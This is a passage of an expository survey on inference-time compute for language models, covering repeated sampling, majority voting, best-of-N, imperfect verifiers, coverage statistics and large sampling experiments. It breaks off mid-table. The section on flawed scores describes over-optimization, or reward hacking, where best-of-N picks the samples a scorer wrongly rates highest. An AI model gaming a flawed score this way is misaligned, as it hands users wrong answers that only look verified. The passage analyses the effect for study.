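# Inference-time reasoning in large language models: repeated sampling, search over prompts and what the evidence says about gains

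## Calling a fixed model many times: methods and terms

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. After training, spending more computation on each question can still improve the answers. A program can put the same question to the model fifty times and keep the most common answer, ask it to revise an earlier attempt, or have it extend many partial solutions and drop the weak ones. Researchers call such methods inference-time reasoning, test-time compute or test-time scaling. These methods leave the weights unchanged, so the model is called a *fixed model*.

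Calling a fixed model many times often raises accuracy, but the reason is harder to establish. More attempts alone raise the chance that at least one is correct. Some methods also use information that the model did not have, such as tests for a computer program, and some may improve the model's reasoning with the same amount of compute.

### How a model produces an answer

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until it reaches an end marker or a length limit. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, distinguish greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, from sampling, which draws a token at random, with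 more probable tokens drawn more often. The same prompt can give different results because each drawn token becomes part of the input for the next, so an unlikely word near the start can lead to a quite different answer.

The *temperature*, T, controls how random the draw is. If token i has the score uᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/T).

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with scores 2 and 1. The higher-scoring token is sampled 73% of the time at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5 and 62% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. A higher temperature gives more varied solutions but may lower their average quality, so developers usually also exclude the least likely tokens from sampling.

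In practice, greedy decoding may not give the same answer every time, though in theory it should. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that numerical precision and the way a server batches its requests can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, which then affects the rest of the text.

A *chain of thought* is the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Xiao and Zhu give an example in which John is twice as old as Mary, Mary will be 10 in three years, and the model must find John's age now. A model that answers immediately may link "twice" with "10" and return 20. Writing out the steps first gives 10 − 3 = 7 for Mary and then 14 for John. Once written, the 7 becomes part of the input the model uses to generate the rest of its response. Developers can prompt a model to write out its steps by including a worked example or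 telling it to think step by step. However, the written steps may not reflect how the model arrived at its answer, and a flawed chain sometimes ends in the right number.

### Three ways to spend more computation

Hariri and colleagues picture a model's possible replies to a prompt as a tree. The prompt is the root, each possible next token is a branch, and each finished answer is a leaf. Extra computation can go into a single path, into many leaves, or into choosing among unfinished paths.

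A program can extend a single path by suppressing the end marker, appending a word such as "Wait", or asking the model to criticise its answer and rewrite it. If the model has answered 20 to the age problem, a second look may reveal that Mary is not 10 yet, and the revised answer is 14. The second look may also replace a correct 14 with a wrong answer. The method is simple to run because there is only one unfinished text, but an early misreading stays in that text and there is no other attempt to fall back on.

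In repeated sampling, the program draws several complete solutions, or *samples*, each generated independently of the others. Suppose five samples of the age problem end in 14, 20, 14, 17 and 26. (Doubling 10 and then subtracting 3 gives 17; adding 3 to Mary's age instead of subtracting it gives 26.) These five make up the *pool*, and the rule that picks one answer from it is a *selector*. The simplest selector picks the most frequent answer, here 14. Most papers call this majority voting or self-consistency, although, as Hariri and colleagues remark, two votes out of five are only a plurality. In *best-of-N*, a program or a scoring model rates each of N samples and the system returns the one with the highest rating. The result depends on how good the ratings are, and a scoring model that favors fluent prose may give the highest rating to a well-written solution that ends in 17.

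*Partial-solution search* scores solutions before they are complete. The program asks the model for several possible opening steps, such as "Mary is 7 now", "Mary is 10 now" and "Mary is 13 now". A scorer rates them, the program drops the weakest, and the model extends the rest. If the scorer is good, this avoids wasted computation such as doubling 13. The risk is that a bad scorer may reject "Mary is 7 now", and if the program drops every path that leads to a correct solution, no later computation can recover one. The score can come from the model's own probabilities, from a separate model trained to estimate the chance of success, or from a few trial completions that start at that step. Dropping a step is safe only if the scorer never rejects a path that could still lead to a correct solution, and Hariri and colleagues note that learned scorers generally don't guarantee this.

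Many systems mix these approaches. For example, a program may search, collect several finished solutions and then take a vote. Surveys also classify the same method differently. Hariri and colleagues class Tree of Thoughts, a 2023 method in which a model proposes and rates intermediate steps, as a search method. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) places it among sequential methods, next to self-revision, while Venktesh, Rathee and Anand (2025), in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, class it as a hybrid. The division that Hariri and colleagues use is the most helpful for weighing evidence because it is based on when competing attempts begin to affect one another. It also shows that the simpler alternative to a search is to draw independent samples with the same budget.

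### The parts around the model

A *verifier* judges whether a candidate is correct. It can be a set of tests for a computer program or a proof checker for a formal proof. Where no such check exists, developers use another model, or the same model with a different prompt, and its verdicts are sometimes wrong. Venktesh and colleagues separate verifiers that check only the final answer from those that check each reasoning step. Step-by-step verifiers give more information about where a solution went wrong, but their training data are laborious to collect. Even simple rules can give wrong verdicts. For example, a rule that compares strings will reject "120 minutes" where the answer key has "2 hours". Verification helps most on tasks that are hard to solve and easy to check.

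*Coverage*, often written pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. It does not depend on which answer the system returns. The age problem above is covered because the correct answer, 14, is in the pool, even if the selector returns 20. The *selection gap* is the difference between coverage and the accuracy of the returned answers. Measuring coverage requires knowing the correct answers, so a user with a new problem cannot measure it.

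The software around a model is its *harness*. It writes the prompts, stores the memory, provides the tools, combines the outputs and determines what happens when a call fails or a selector returns nothing. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, treat a success rate as a property of the model together with the protocol, the tasks, the information visible to the solver, the environment, the harness and the budget. The same model can therefore get different scores if any of the other factors changes.

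A *reasoning model* has had further training, usually by reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early examples. The user sends one request and gets one answer back, with perhaps thousands of tokens of reasoning in between. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that the same Qwen-4B weights averaged 8,728 tokens per question and 77.1% accuracy with the thinking mode on, against 1,943 tokens and 53.0% with it off. The model learned in training to lengthen a single line of reasoning, whereas a harness that makes fifty calls and votes on the results is a program outside the model. Developers can combine the two, and pools of fifty samples from a reasoning model are common, though expensive.

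### What to count as cost

Almost every method in this field makes the model write more, so a comparison needs a unit of cost.

The number of calls is the easiest to count. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) lists the number for some standard set-ups: one for a chain of thought, seven for an answer with three rounds of criticism and revision, nine for eight samples and a final choice by the model, and nine for a debate among three copies of a model. But calls vary greatly in length, so Mirzaei counts output tokens over all calls, including critiques the user never sees. Other researchers also count input tokens, which matter for methods that make the model repeatedly reread its earlier work.

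The cost of a call depends on the types of tokens as well as their number, because prices differ widely between types. In the coding-agent runs of *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), at low thinking effort, output made up 3.6% of the tokens and 53.6% of the cost. Input that the provider had already cached made up 89.9% of the tokens and 26.8% of the cost. For reasoning models, *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that reasoning accounts for a median 94.7% of the cost. A model with a lower price per token can still cost more per attempt. Yang and colleagues paid $3.20 per million output tokens for GLM-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 5.5, yet a single attempt at a mathematics problem cost $0.175 with GLM-5 and $0.103 with Opus. If output dominated both bills, GLM-5 must have generated about ten times as many output tokens.

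Independent samples can run in parallel, in which case the waiting time is that of the longest sample (*Zero-Overhead Introspection for Adaptive Test-Time Compute*, 2025). Rounds of revision have to run one after another. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) ranked 14 models by efficiency on a set of school mathematics problems. Counting all tokens instead of only output tokens barely changed the ranking (a rank correlation of 0.987), but using elapsed time changed it a great deal (0.270). *ATEST* (2026) criticizes methods that budget by sample count alone, because energy use and hardware load can also differ for the same number of samples.

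An experiment in *Thinking Before You Speak* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) shows how the choice of unit can reverse a ranking. Before each reasoning step, the method has the model write a short note on where the solution stands and what to do next, using examples from a library. The prompts are long and the outputs are short. On a set of competition problems, the method reached 61% accuracy, the same as a vote over five samples. The last two rows of the table use the ratios of output price to input price that Yang and colleagues list, 3.2 for GLM-5 and 5 for Opus 5.5, with no discount for cached input.

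| Average cost per question | Liu and colleagues' method | Vote over five samples |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 1,000 | 2,217 |
| Input tokens | 18,164 | 13,335 |
| All tokens | 19,163 | 15,552 |
| Price, in input-token equivalents, at a ratio of 3.2 | 21,362 | 20,430 |
| Price, in input-token equivalents, at a ratio of 5 | 23,162 | 24,421 |

The new method uses far fewer output tokens than the vote but more tokens in total. It is cheaper only when an output token costs more than about four times as much as an input token. Liu and colleagues also report that their method took about half the time, but they made their calls one at a time. If the five samples had run in parallel, the vote would probably have finished first, because one sample took on average about a fifth of the vote's total time and the steps of the new method must run in sequence.

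### Benchmarks that recur

Six test sets come up repeatedly in this literature.

- GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, 1,319 of them in the test portion, each with a whole number as its answer.
- MATH-500 is a selection of 500 competition mathematics problems whose answers are often formulas; Liu and colleagues used it for the comparison above.
- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a yearly contest for strong secondary-school students, with whole-number answers from 0 to 999.
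- Game of 24 gives four numbers, and the solver must combine them by basic arithmetic, using each once, to make 24.
- SWE-bench takes real problem reports from open-source Python projects and asks for a change to the code that makes the project's tests pass.
- ARC-AGI, in its original form, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that links them and apply it to a new grid.

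The form of the answer affects which methods can work. Voting works well for AIME, where equal answers are written the same way, but is hard to apply to SWE-bench, where two correct code changes may have almost no lines in common. In Game of 24, anyone can check a proposed solution in seconds without knowing the answer in advance. A search there has a perfect verifier that needs almost no compute, which is rare in practical problems.

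### Three possible sources of a gain

If a new method beats a single chain of thought by ten percentage points, the gain may come only from drawing more samples. The natural test is to use the same amount of compute to draw independent samples from the same model and take a vote. Mirzaei plots the accuracy of such voting against the compute used and checks whether a method lands above the curve. If voting also gains ten points with the same compute, the new method's other features have not improved accuracy.

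Outside information, such as tests, labelled examples or an expert's hint, may also explain a gain. Evidence for this is that the gain shrinks when the experimenter withholds the information, or that the baseline catches up when it receives the same help. Such help is sometimes easy to overlook. Huang and colleagues, cited by Mirzaei, found that reported gains from self-correction often depended on using the correct answer to decide when to stop correcting. The comparison in the table above has a similar flaw. Liu and colleagues filtered their library of examples by using the known solutions to the test questions to check which examples led to correct answers. The vote over five samples had no such filter.

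The most interesting explanation for a gain is that one procedure is better than another given the same resources, but this also requires the most evidence. The advantage must remain when both methods have the same resources, information and prompt wording, preferably with resources measured in more than one unit. In one comparison using GPT-4o-mini in *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026), tree search and independent sampling already used similar amounts of computation. Once independent sampling used a matching prompt, it found as much as the tree search had. A better prompt is a real improvement if it contains no hints about the answer, but it is not evidence that tree search helps. When the claim concerns only the choice among candidates, applying both selectors to the same pool is a cleaner test because nothing else can differ.

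The sources of a gain can also depend on one another. Sampling a hundred computer programs and testing them is of little use if none passes, but without tests or some other check, a user may not be able to tell which program works. Removing either the repeated samples or the check may eliminate the gain entirely, and then there is no sensible way to say how much each contributed.

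## What probability theory predicts about sampling and choosing

Basic probability theory sets an upper limit on the gain from repeated sampling when each new sample is no better than the first. It also shows how much of that gain can be lost when a selector has to return a single answer.

### Coverage of one problem

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each sample, and the samples are independent. One sample fails with probability 1 − p, so k samples all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The coverage of that problem is therefore

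pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The chance that every sample fails falls exponentially with the number of samples. Reaching 95% coverage takes 9 samples at p = 0.3, 59 at p = 0.05 and 299 at p = 0.01. For small p the number is about 3/p, and if p is zero, no number of samples is enough.

In practice, researchers do not know p and have to estimate coverage from a finite pool of n samples, of which c are correct. Putting c/n into the formula in place of p gives too low an estimate on average. For example, if p = 0.5 and k = 2, the true coverage is 75%. With a pool of two samples, a quarter of pools contain no correct sample, half contain one and a quarter contain two. The formula gives 0%, 75% and 100% for these pools, which averages to 62.5%.

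Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, use an unbiased estimator that they credit to a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues. It is the share of all possible choices of k samples from the pool that include at least one correct sample. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k samples from n, and C(n − c, k) of them contain only wrong ones, so the estimate is

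1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

For the pools of two, this gives 0% a quarter of the time and 100% otherwise, which averages to the correct 75%. With ten samples, three of them correct, and k = 5, 21 of the 252 possible sets of five contain no correct sample, so the estimate is 91.7%. The obvious method would give 83.2%. The estimator needs a pool of at least k samples, and it cannot distinguish very hard problems from impossible ones. If none of 1,000 samples is correct, the estimate is zero whether p is 0 or 0.0001.

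### Why failures on a benchmark fall as a power law

Benchmarks contain problems of unequal difficulty, so their average coverage rises more slowly than the formula for one problem suggests. Suppose a model solves half of the problems with probability 0.5 per sample and the other half with probability 0.01. Ten samples cover nearly all of the easy half but less than a tenth of the hard half, which gives 54.7% overall. If every problem had the average success rate of 25.5%, ten samples would cover 94.7%. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that, for any given average success rate, any spread in difficulty lowers coverage once there are two or more samples.

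With a whole range of difficulties, the shape of the curve changes too. A convenient way to describe such a range is the Beta distribution, in which the density of problems with success probability p is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. A small value of a means that many problems have p close to zero. To get the average failure rate after k samples, multiply this density by (1 − p)ᵏ and integrate over p. The multiplication only raises the exponent of (1 − p), so the result is another standard Beta integral:

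average failure rate = Γ(a + b) Γ(b + k) / [Γ(b) Γ(a + b + k)] ≈ [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] · k⁻ᵃ for large k.

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. In the simplest case, a = b = 1, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and the failure rate is exactly 1/(k + 1), or 10% after nine samples and 1% after 99. If every problem had p = 0.5, the failure rate would be 0.2% after nine samples.

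After k samples, the unsolved problems are mostly those whose chance p of being solved by a single sample is below about 1/k. If p follows a Beta distribution with first parameter a, the share of problems with p below some small value x is proportional to xᵃ, so the share still unsolved is proportional to k⁻ᵃ. Each problem's own failure rate falls exponentially, but the overall rate follows a slower power law because there are always harder problems left. Halving the failure rate takes a fixed number of extra samples on an exponential curve, but on a power law the number of samples has to be multiplied by 2^(1/a), which is 2 when a = 1, 4 when a = 0.5 and about 10 when a = 0.3.

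Schaeffer and colleagues show that the result does not depend on the Beta distribution. They work with the negative logarithm of coverage, which is nearly equal to the failure rate when coverage is high. For large k, it follows a power law with exponent b if the density of problems with success rate p behaves like pᵇ⁻¹ near p = 0. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. If every problem has a success rate well above zero, the failure rate eventually falls exponentially. For Pythia, a family of small open models, they fit exponents from 0.19 to 0.37 on competition mathematics. At those exponents, halving the negative logarithm of coverage takes between about 6.5 and 36 times as many samples.

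Coverage can follow a smooth power law over thousands of samples without any improvement in reasoning. The derivation assumes that the model's chance of solving each problem never changes, so one would expect the same curve from more attempts alone. If the model can never solve some share of the problems, coverage cannot exceed one minus that share. Over a limited range of k, those problems are hard to distinguish from ones that the model solves once in a million samples.

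The theory also gives a way to forecast coverage with less sampling. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a distribution to the success rates of individual problems and calculate the coverage curve from it, instead of extending the measured curve. On synthetic data with a known exponent, this cut the relative error about tenfold, a reduction that would otherwise have taken 100 to 10,000 times as much sampling. The forecast still depends on the distribution's fitted shape near p = 0, where there are the fewest correct samples to fit.

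Training may change the exponent. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) derives this for a linear predictor trained on N examples whose targets contain different amounts of noise. An attempt succeeds if a fresh draw of the target falls close enough to the prediction. As N grows, the exponent rises and then levels off at a value set by how common the noisiest examples are. Levi concludes that a developer should train until the exponent stops rising and then put resources into more attempts. The predictor is far simpler than a language model, and the randomness is in the target instead of the answer, although Levi argues that this difference does not affect the exponent. Two small tests on real data gave similar results.

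### The answer a vote settles on

By the law of large numbers, each answer's share of the pool approaches the model's probability of giving that answer as the pool grows. A vote over enough samples therefore returns the model's most probable answer. If that answer is right, voting accuracy on the problem rises to 100%. If it is wrong, accuracy falls to zero while coverage rises to 100%.

Suppose the right answer has probability 0.3 on each of two problems. On problem A, one wrong answer has probability 0.4, and the remaining 0.3 is spread over many answers that are each too rare to win the vote. On problem B, seven wrong answers have probability 0.1 each. The table gives the chance that a vote picks the right answer, with ties broken at random.

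| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage with 10 samples | 97% | 97% |
| One sample is right | 30% | 30% |
| Vote over 10 samples is right | 35% | 57% |
| Vote over 100 samples is right | 11% | over 99% |
| Limit of the vote | 0% | 100% |

The two problems have the same coverage at every sample size, because coverage depends only on the probability of the right answer. Voting accuracy also depends on how the errors are distributed. On problem A, voting over ten samples is slightly more accurate than taking one sample, because the rare answers seldom win. With more samples, the common wrong answer wins more often, and accuracy falls below that of a single sample.

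As the number of samples grows, the accuracy of voting over a whole benchmark approaches the share of problems whose most probable answer is right. Bay and Yearick call this limit the modal ceiling. Accuracy can rise and then fall toward the limit, because it may level off quickly on problems like B while it keeps falling on problems like A.

Voting selects the most common answer, so the right answer can win with less than half the votes. Condorcet's jury theorem concerns a choice between two options, where each voter must be right more than half the time. With many possible answers, a model that is right 30% of the time can still win the vote if its errors are scattered across different answers. In a set of MATH-500 samples that Bay and Yearick analysed, more than half of the problems that voting solves in the limit of many samples were ones the model solved less than half the time.

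A vote can also beat greedy decoding, because the probability of an answer is the sum over all the chains of thought that lead to it. The right answer may be the most probable overall even when the path that greedy decoding follows ends in a wrong one. This gain needs no outside information, since the extra samples help find which answer the model already favors. A developer can raise the limit only by changing the probabilities, for example with a different prompt or temperature. Bay and Yearick predict that settings which spread the answers more widely will raise the limit, but leave that experiment to later work.

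### How many samples voting and best-of-N need

The number of samples a vote needs depends on the gap Δ, the probability of the right answer minus that of the most probable wrong answer. It is 0.2 on problem B and −0.1 on problem A. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms*, prove that voting needs on the order of 1/Δ² samples, while best-of-N needs on the order of 1/Δ. More exactly, to be right with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to draw

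- 2 ln(1/δ) / Δ² samples for voting;
- 2 ln(1/δ) / Δ samples for best-of-N.

The dependence on Δ provably cannot be improved in general. On some problems, taking 1/Δ² samples for voting, or 1/Δ for best-of-N, still leaves a substantial chance of failure.

After n samples, the correct answer leads the most likely wrong answer by nΔ votes on average, but the lead varies randomly by on the order of √n votes. The average lead exceeds this variation only when n is larger than about 1/Δ². Best-of-N, as the theorem defines it, succeeds if at least one sample is correct. Each sample is correct with probability at least Δ, so about 1/Δ samples are enough.

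The theorem assumes that the samples are independent draws from the same distribution, that Δ is positive, and that the score best-of-N uses is highest only for the right answer. The last assumption matters most, because it means best-of-N succeeds whenever any sample is right, so its accuracy equals coverage. Huang, Li and colleagues argue that this assumption loses no generality, because when Δ is positive the model's own answer probabilities form such a score. However, a user does not know those probabilities and would have to estimate them by counting samples, as a vote does. In practice, the faster rate requires a scorer that recognizes the right answer by other means. The theorem therefore shows how much a perfect scorer would help, not that best-of-N makes better use of the same information.

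With a perfect scorer, the gap Δ can also be a poor guide to how many samples best-of-N needs. Suppose a right answer has probability 0.51 and a single wrong one has 0.49, so Δ = 0.02. A vote over 1/Δ² = 2,500 samples is right only about 84% of the time. The corresponding figure for best-of-N is 1/Δ = 50 samples, yet five samples already contain the right answer 97% of the time. On problem A, where Δ is negative and the theorem does not apply, best-of-N with a perfect scorer reaches 97% accuracy with ten samples, while the vote's accuracy approaches zero as the number of samples grows.

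The close contest is a counterexample to a rule of thumb from Bay and Yearick, who suggest that a vote stabilizes after a number of samples on the order of the effective number of answers. This number is 1/Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is the probability of answer i. With probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 it is about 2, but the vote needs thousands of samples to stabilize. The rule may work for the average over a benchmark if few problems are this close.

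### The limit set by an imperfect verifier

Most verifiers sometimes accept a wrong answer. Suppose a program draws samples until the verifier accepts one and then returns it. The verifier accepts right answers at rate t and wrong ones at rate f. A sample is right and accepted with probability pt, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an accepted answer is right is

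pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

This expression does not depend on the number of samples. Drawing more samples therefore makes it more likely that the verifier accepts something, but does not make the accepted answer more reliable. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) conclude that any verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers limits the accuracy resampling can reach, however many samples are drawn.

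An imperfect verifier puts a low ceiling on accuracy when problems are hard. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, so t = 1 and f = 0.05. If 10% of samples are right (p = 0.1), an accepted answer is right about 69% of the time. If only 1% are right (p = 0.01), that falls to about 17%, because accepted wrong answers outnumber right ones. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by t/f, which is 20 here, so odds of 1 to 9 become 20 to 9, and odds of 1 to 99 become 20 to 99. For accepted answers to be 95% reliable at p = 0.01, the verifier could accept only about one in 1,900 wrong answers.

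If the verifier never accepts a wrong answer, as with a sound proof checker, rejecting right answers only adds time, because the program can keep sampling. If the verifier accepts some wrong answers, rejecting right ones also reduces accuracy, because the program draws more wrong samples before the verifier accepts a right one. In the example, lowering t from 1 to 0.5 reduces the ceiling at p = 0.1 from 69% to 53%.

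A weak model therefore cannot always catch up with a strong one by resampling. If the strong model is right 75% of the time on its first sample, a weak model with a 69% ceiling will never match it, however many samples it draws. Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern on coding tasks. They also found that weaker models' programs were more often wrong even when they passed the tests.

Over a mixed benchmark, a larger budget can do harm if wrong answers have a cost. Return to the benchmark on which half the problems have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.01, with the same verifier. A program that gives up when the verifier has accepted nothing has these results:

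| Maximum samples per problem | Right answer returned | Wrong answer returned | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5% | 3.7% | 70.8% | 21.8 points |
| 5 | 48.7% | 13.3% | 38.0% | 35.4 points |
| No limit | 56.0% | 44.0% | 0% | 12.0 points |

The share of right answers never falls as the number of samples grows. But the easy problems get an answer early, and later samples mostly add wrong answers to hard problems. If a wrong answer is as harmful as a right one is useful, five samples are better than an unlimited number.

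The formula treats f as a fixed rate for each problem, which is reasonable when the verifier is a fixed set of tests. An accepted program will pass the same tests again, so rerunning them adds no information. New tests can help to the extent that they catch errors the original tests miss.

### Why maximizing a flawed score can lower accuracy

A verifier that accepts or rejects at least gives a stable ceiling on each problem. With best-of-N and a flawed score, accuracy can rise and then fall on a single problem. Suppose that 30% of samples are right and receive a score of 0.99. Another 69% are wrong and receive 0. The last 1% are wrong but receive 1.00. Best-of-N returns a right answer only if the pool contains at least one right sample and none of the 1%, which has probability

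0.99ᴺ − 0.69ᴺ.

The probability of choosing a correct answer is 30% with one sample, peaks at 88% with ten, then falls to 37% with a hundred and below 1% with five hundred. The scorer is accurate on nearly every sample, but picking the highest-scoring sample from a large pool selects for the ones it gets wrong. Researchers call this over-optimization or reward hacking.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this into a general bound. Let ε² be the average squared error of the score over the model's samples. For questions with a right and a wrong answer, one of their theorems implies that once N is at least 1/p, the accuracy lost relative to a perfect choice is at most a constant times

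e⁻ᵖᴺ + √(Nε²).

The first term covers the chance that the pool contains no right answer, and it shrinks as N grows. The second comes from the scorer and grows with N. Best-of-N returns any particular response at most N times as often as a single sample would, so rare scoring errors can become up to N times as common among the returned answers. Averaged over all responses, this amplification raises the expected error to at most √(Nε²). For answers of graded quality, the first term of the more general bound falls roughly as 1/N.

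In the example, ε² is about 0.01. The second term is about 0.3 at N = 10 and reaches 1 at N = 100, where the bound no longer guarantees anything. Huang, Block and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss does grow as √(Nε²), up to logarithmic factors. These are worst cases, and best-of-N may keep improving for much longer if a scorer's errors are not concentrated among its highest scores. But a user usually cannot tell in advance which N is best, and it can differ from one prompt to the next.

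They propose a method that avoids this decline by choosing at random instead of always taking the highest-scoring response. It draws a pool of responses, uses the pool to set a threshold, and returns a response with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold. A separate parameter controls how strongly the method favors high scores. With a suitable setting in the example, the threshold is zero, and right answers and high-scoring wrong ones have almost the same chance per sample. Since the right ones are 30 times as common, the method returns a right answer about 97% of the time, however large the pool.

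For a fixed setting, the method guarantees that performance never drops below a certain level as N grows. With the best setting, the loss is as small as any method can ensure, up to a constant factor. The best setting depends on the scorer's error and on how often the model gives good responses, and neither is usually known. For questions with right or wrong answers, best-of-N with a well-chosen N has nearly the same guarantee, so the method's main advantage there is that extra samples do no harm.

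### What an effective sample size measures

Sampling experiments often report an average over a benchmark, and a large number of samples can make that average look more precise than it is. Samples of the same problem tend to succeed or fail together because they share its difficulty. If ρ is the correlation between the correctness of two samples of the same problem, n samples of it carry as much information about the average as

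n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This is the *effective sample size*, which Bay and Yearick take from the theory of surveys, where people from the same household tend to give similar answers.

The formula comes from the variance of a sum. If s is the average success rate, a single result has variance s(1 − s). The variance of the sum of n results is made up of n such variances plus n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρs(1 − s). The total is ns(1 − s)[1 + (n − 1)ρ], which is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times as large as it would be for independent results. As n grows, the effective sample size approaches 1/ρ.

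Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems, s = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5. With one sample per problem, the standard error of the average is 5 percentage points. With 100 samples per problem, or 10,000 calls, it is still 3.6 points. Testing 200 problems once each gives nearly the same precision with 200 calls. These figures treat the problems as a random selection from a larger population. If a researcher only wants the model's average on these 100 problems, more samples per problem keep reducing the error.

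A vote over a hundred samples can be much more accurate than a vote over two, even when ρ = 0.5 and the formula gives the hundred an effective size of about two. This is possible when ρ reflects differences in difficulty between problems. On any one problem, the difficulty is fixed, and separate samples from the same model with the same prompt and settings are independent. Problem B above could belong to a benchmark with ρ = 0.5, and voting accuracy on it would still rise from 57% with ten samples to over 99% with a hundred, while accuracy on Problem A would still fall. A larger vote helps when the most probable answer is right, and ρ does not measure that.

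Bay and Yearick checked the distinction on five separate runs of one small model. The total correlation was roughly 0.4, and almost all of it came from differences between problems. Differences between runs on the same problem contributed about 0.0007.

Voting can help less when different models, or the same model with different prompts, tend to make the same mistakes on the same problem. Bay and Yearick cite a study of nine judge models whose errors had an average correlation of about 0.39, which makes the nine worth about two independent votes. To use the formula this way, a researcher has to measure how the voters' errors coincide and cannot substitute a correlation that only reflects the mix of easy and hard problems.

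## Large sampling experiments

Probability theory predicts that coverage keeps rising slowly with more samples, while voting accuracy levels off early. Several groups have drawn between 80 and 10,000 samples per problem, enough to see both effects. Their results also show how much of the added coverage a user could turn into correct answers.

### Ten thousand samples per problem

Most later work builds on an experiment from 2024. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew 10,000 samples per problem from two open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which have 8 and 70 billion weights. They kept the prompt and settings fixed, so the attempts differed only through the random choice of tokens. The problems came from four sources:

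- 128 word problems from GSM8K;
- 128 competition problems from MATH, the larger collection behind MATH-500;
- 130 mathematical statements from MiniF2F, to be proved in Lean, a language with an automatic proof checker;
- programming contest problems from CodeContests.

The fifth task was SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench in which each fix changes a single file. Each attempt is a whole session in which the model uses software tools to explore and edit a project. The Llama models could not take in enough text for this, so Brown and colleagues used another open model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct. They stopped at 250 attempts per issue.

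Coverage on SWE-bench Lite rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. On all five tasks, GPT-4o beat the weaker models when each had a single attempt, but with enough attempts the weaker models' coverage passed GPT-4o's single-attempt score. Very small models had the largest relative gains. Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests, and Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. But all eight Pythia models that Brown and colleagues tried stayed at zero on CodeContests after 10,000 samples.

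The 56% and the 43% measure different things. An issue counts toward the 56% if any of the 250 changes passes the benchmark's tests, whereas the 43% system had to commit to one change. Those tests come from the developers' own fix, so a programmer with a newly reported bug would not have them. The extra 40 points over a single attempt therefore depend on outside information as well as more computation. The paper's cost comparison also depends on these tests. Five DeepSeek attempts per issue solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51, but the saving is available only to someone who already has tests as good as the benchmark's. Lean proofs avoid this problem because checking a proof requires no outside information beyond the statement to be proved.

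The tests also have faults that matter more as the number of attempts grows. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite issues had test suites that could pass or fail the same code on different runs. If a wrong change has a 1% chance of passing such a suite, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 250 wrong changes will pass. Results were similar without these issues, so the inconsistent tests did not produce the main finding. In CodeContests, the tests reject at least one solution that the dataset lists as correct for 35 of the 122 problems with known Python solutions. On those problems, a correct program must also happen to print the particular output that the tests expect.

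Brown and colleagues noticed that the coverage curves of models from one family look alike except for a shift along a logarithmic axis. A weaker model would need a fixed multiple of the stronger model's samples to reach the same coverage, and both would have the same power-law exponent. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) instead found that on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, the curves were steeper for models with more training. Their models had up to 17 billion weights and were trained with different amounts of computation. A formula fitted to smaller training runs and at most 32 samples predicted the remaining results with an average error of 2.8 percentage points. This agrees with Levi's theory that training can raise the exponent, and it suggests that better-trained models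 gain more from each doubling of the sample count, at least on code.

### Coverage and voting on the same pools

GSM8K and MATH have no automatic checker, so Brown and colleagues tried three selectors: a vote, best-of-N with a reward model (a model trained to score answers), and a vote weighted by those scores. On MATH with Llama-3-8B, coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. Over the same range, the largest accuracy gain with any selector was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

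Bay and Yearick reanalysed the released GSM8K samples and a separate release of 256 samples per problem from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on MATH-500. The table also includes a reasoning model that Hariri and colleagues sampled 80 times on each of 120 contest problems.

| Problems and model | Samples per problem | One sample | Vote | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | 10,000 | 77% | 87% | 100% |
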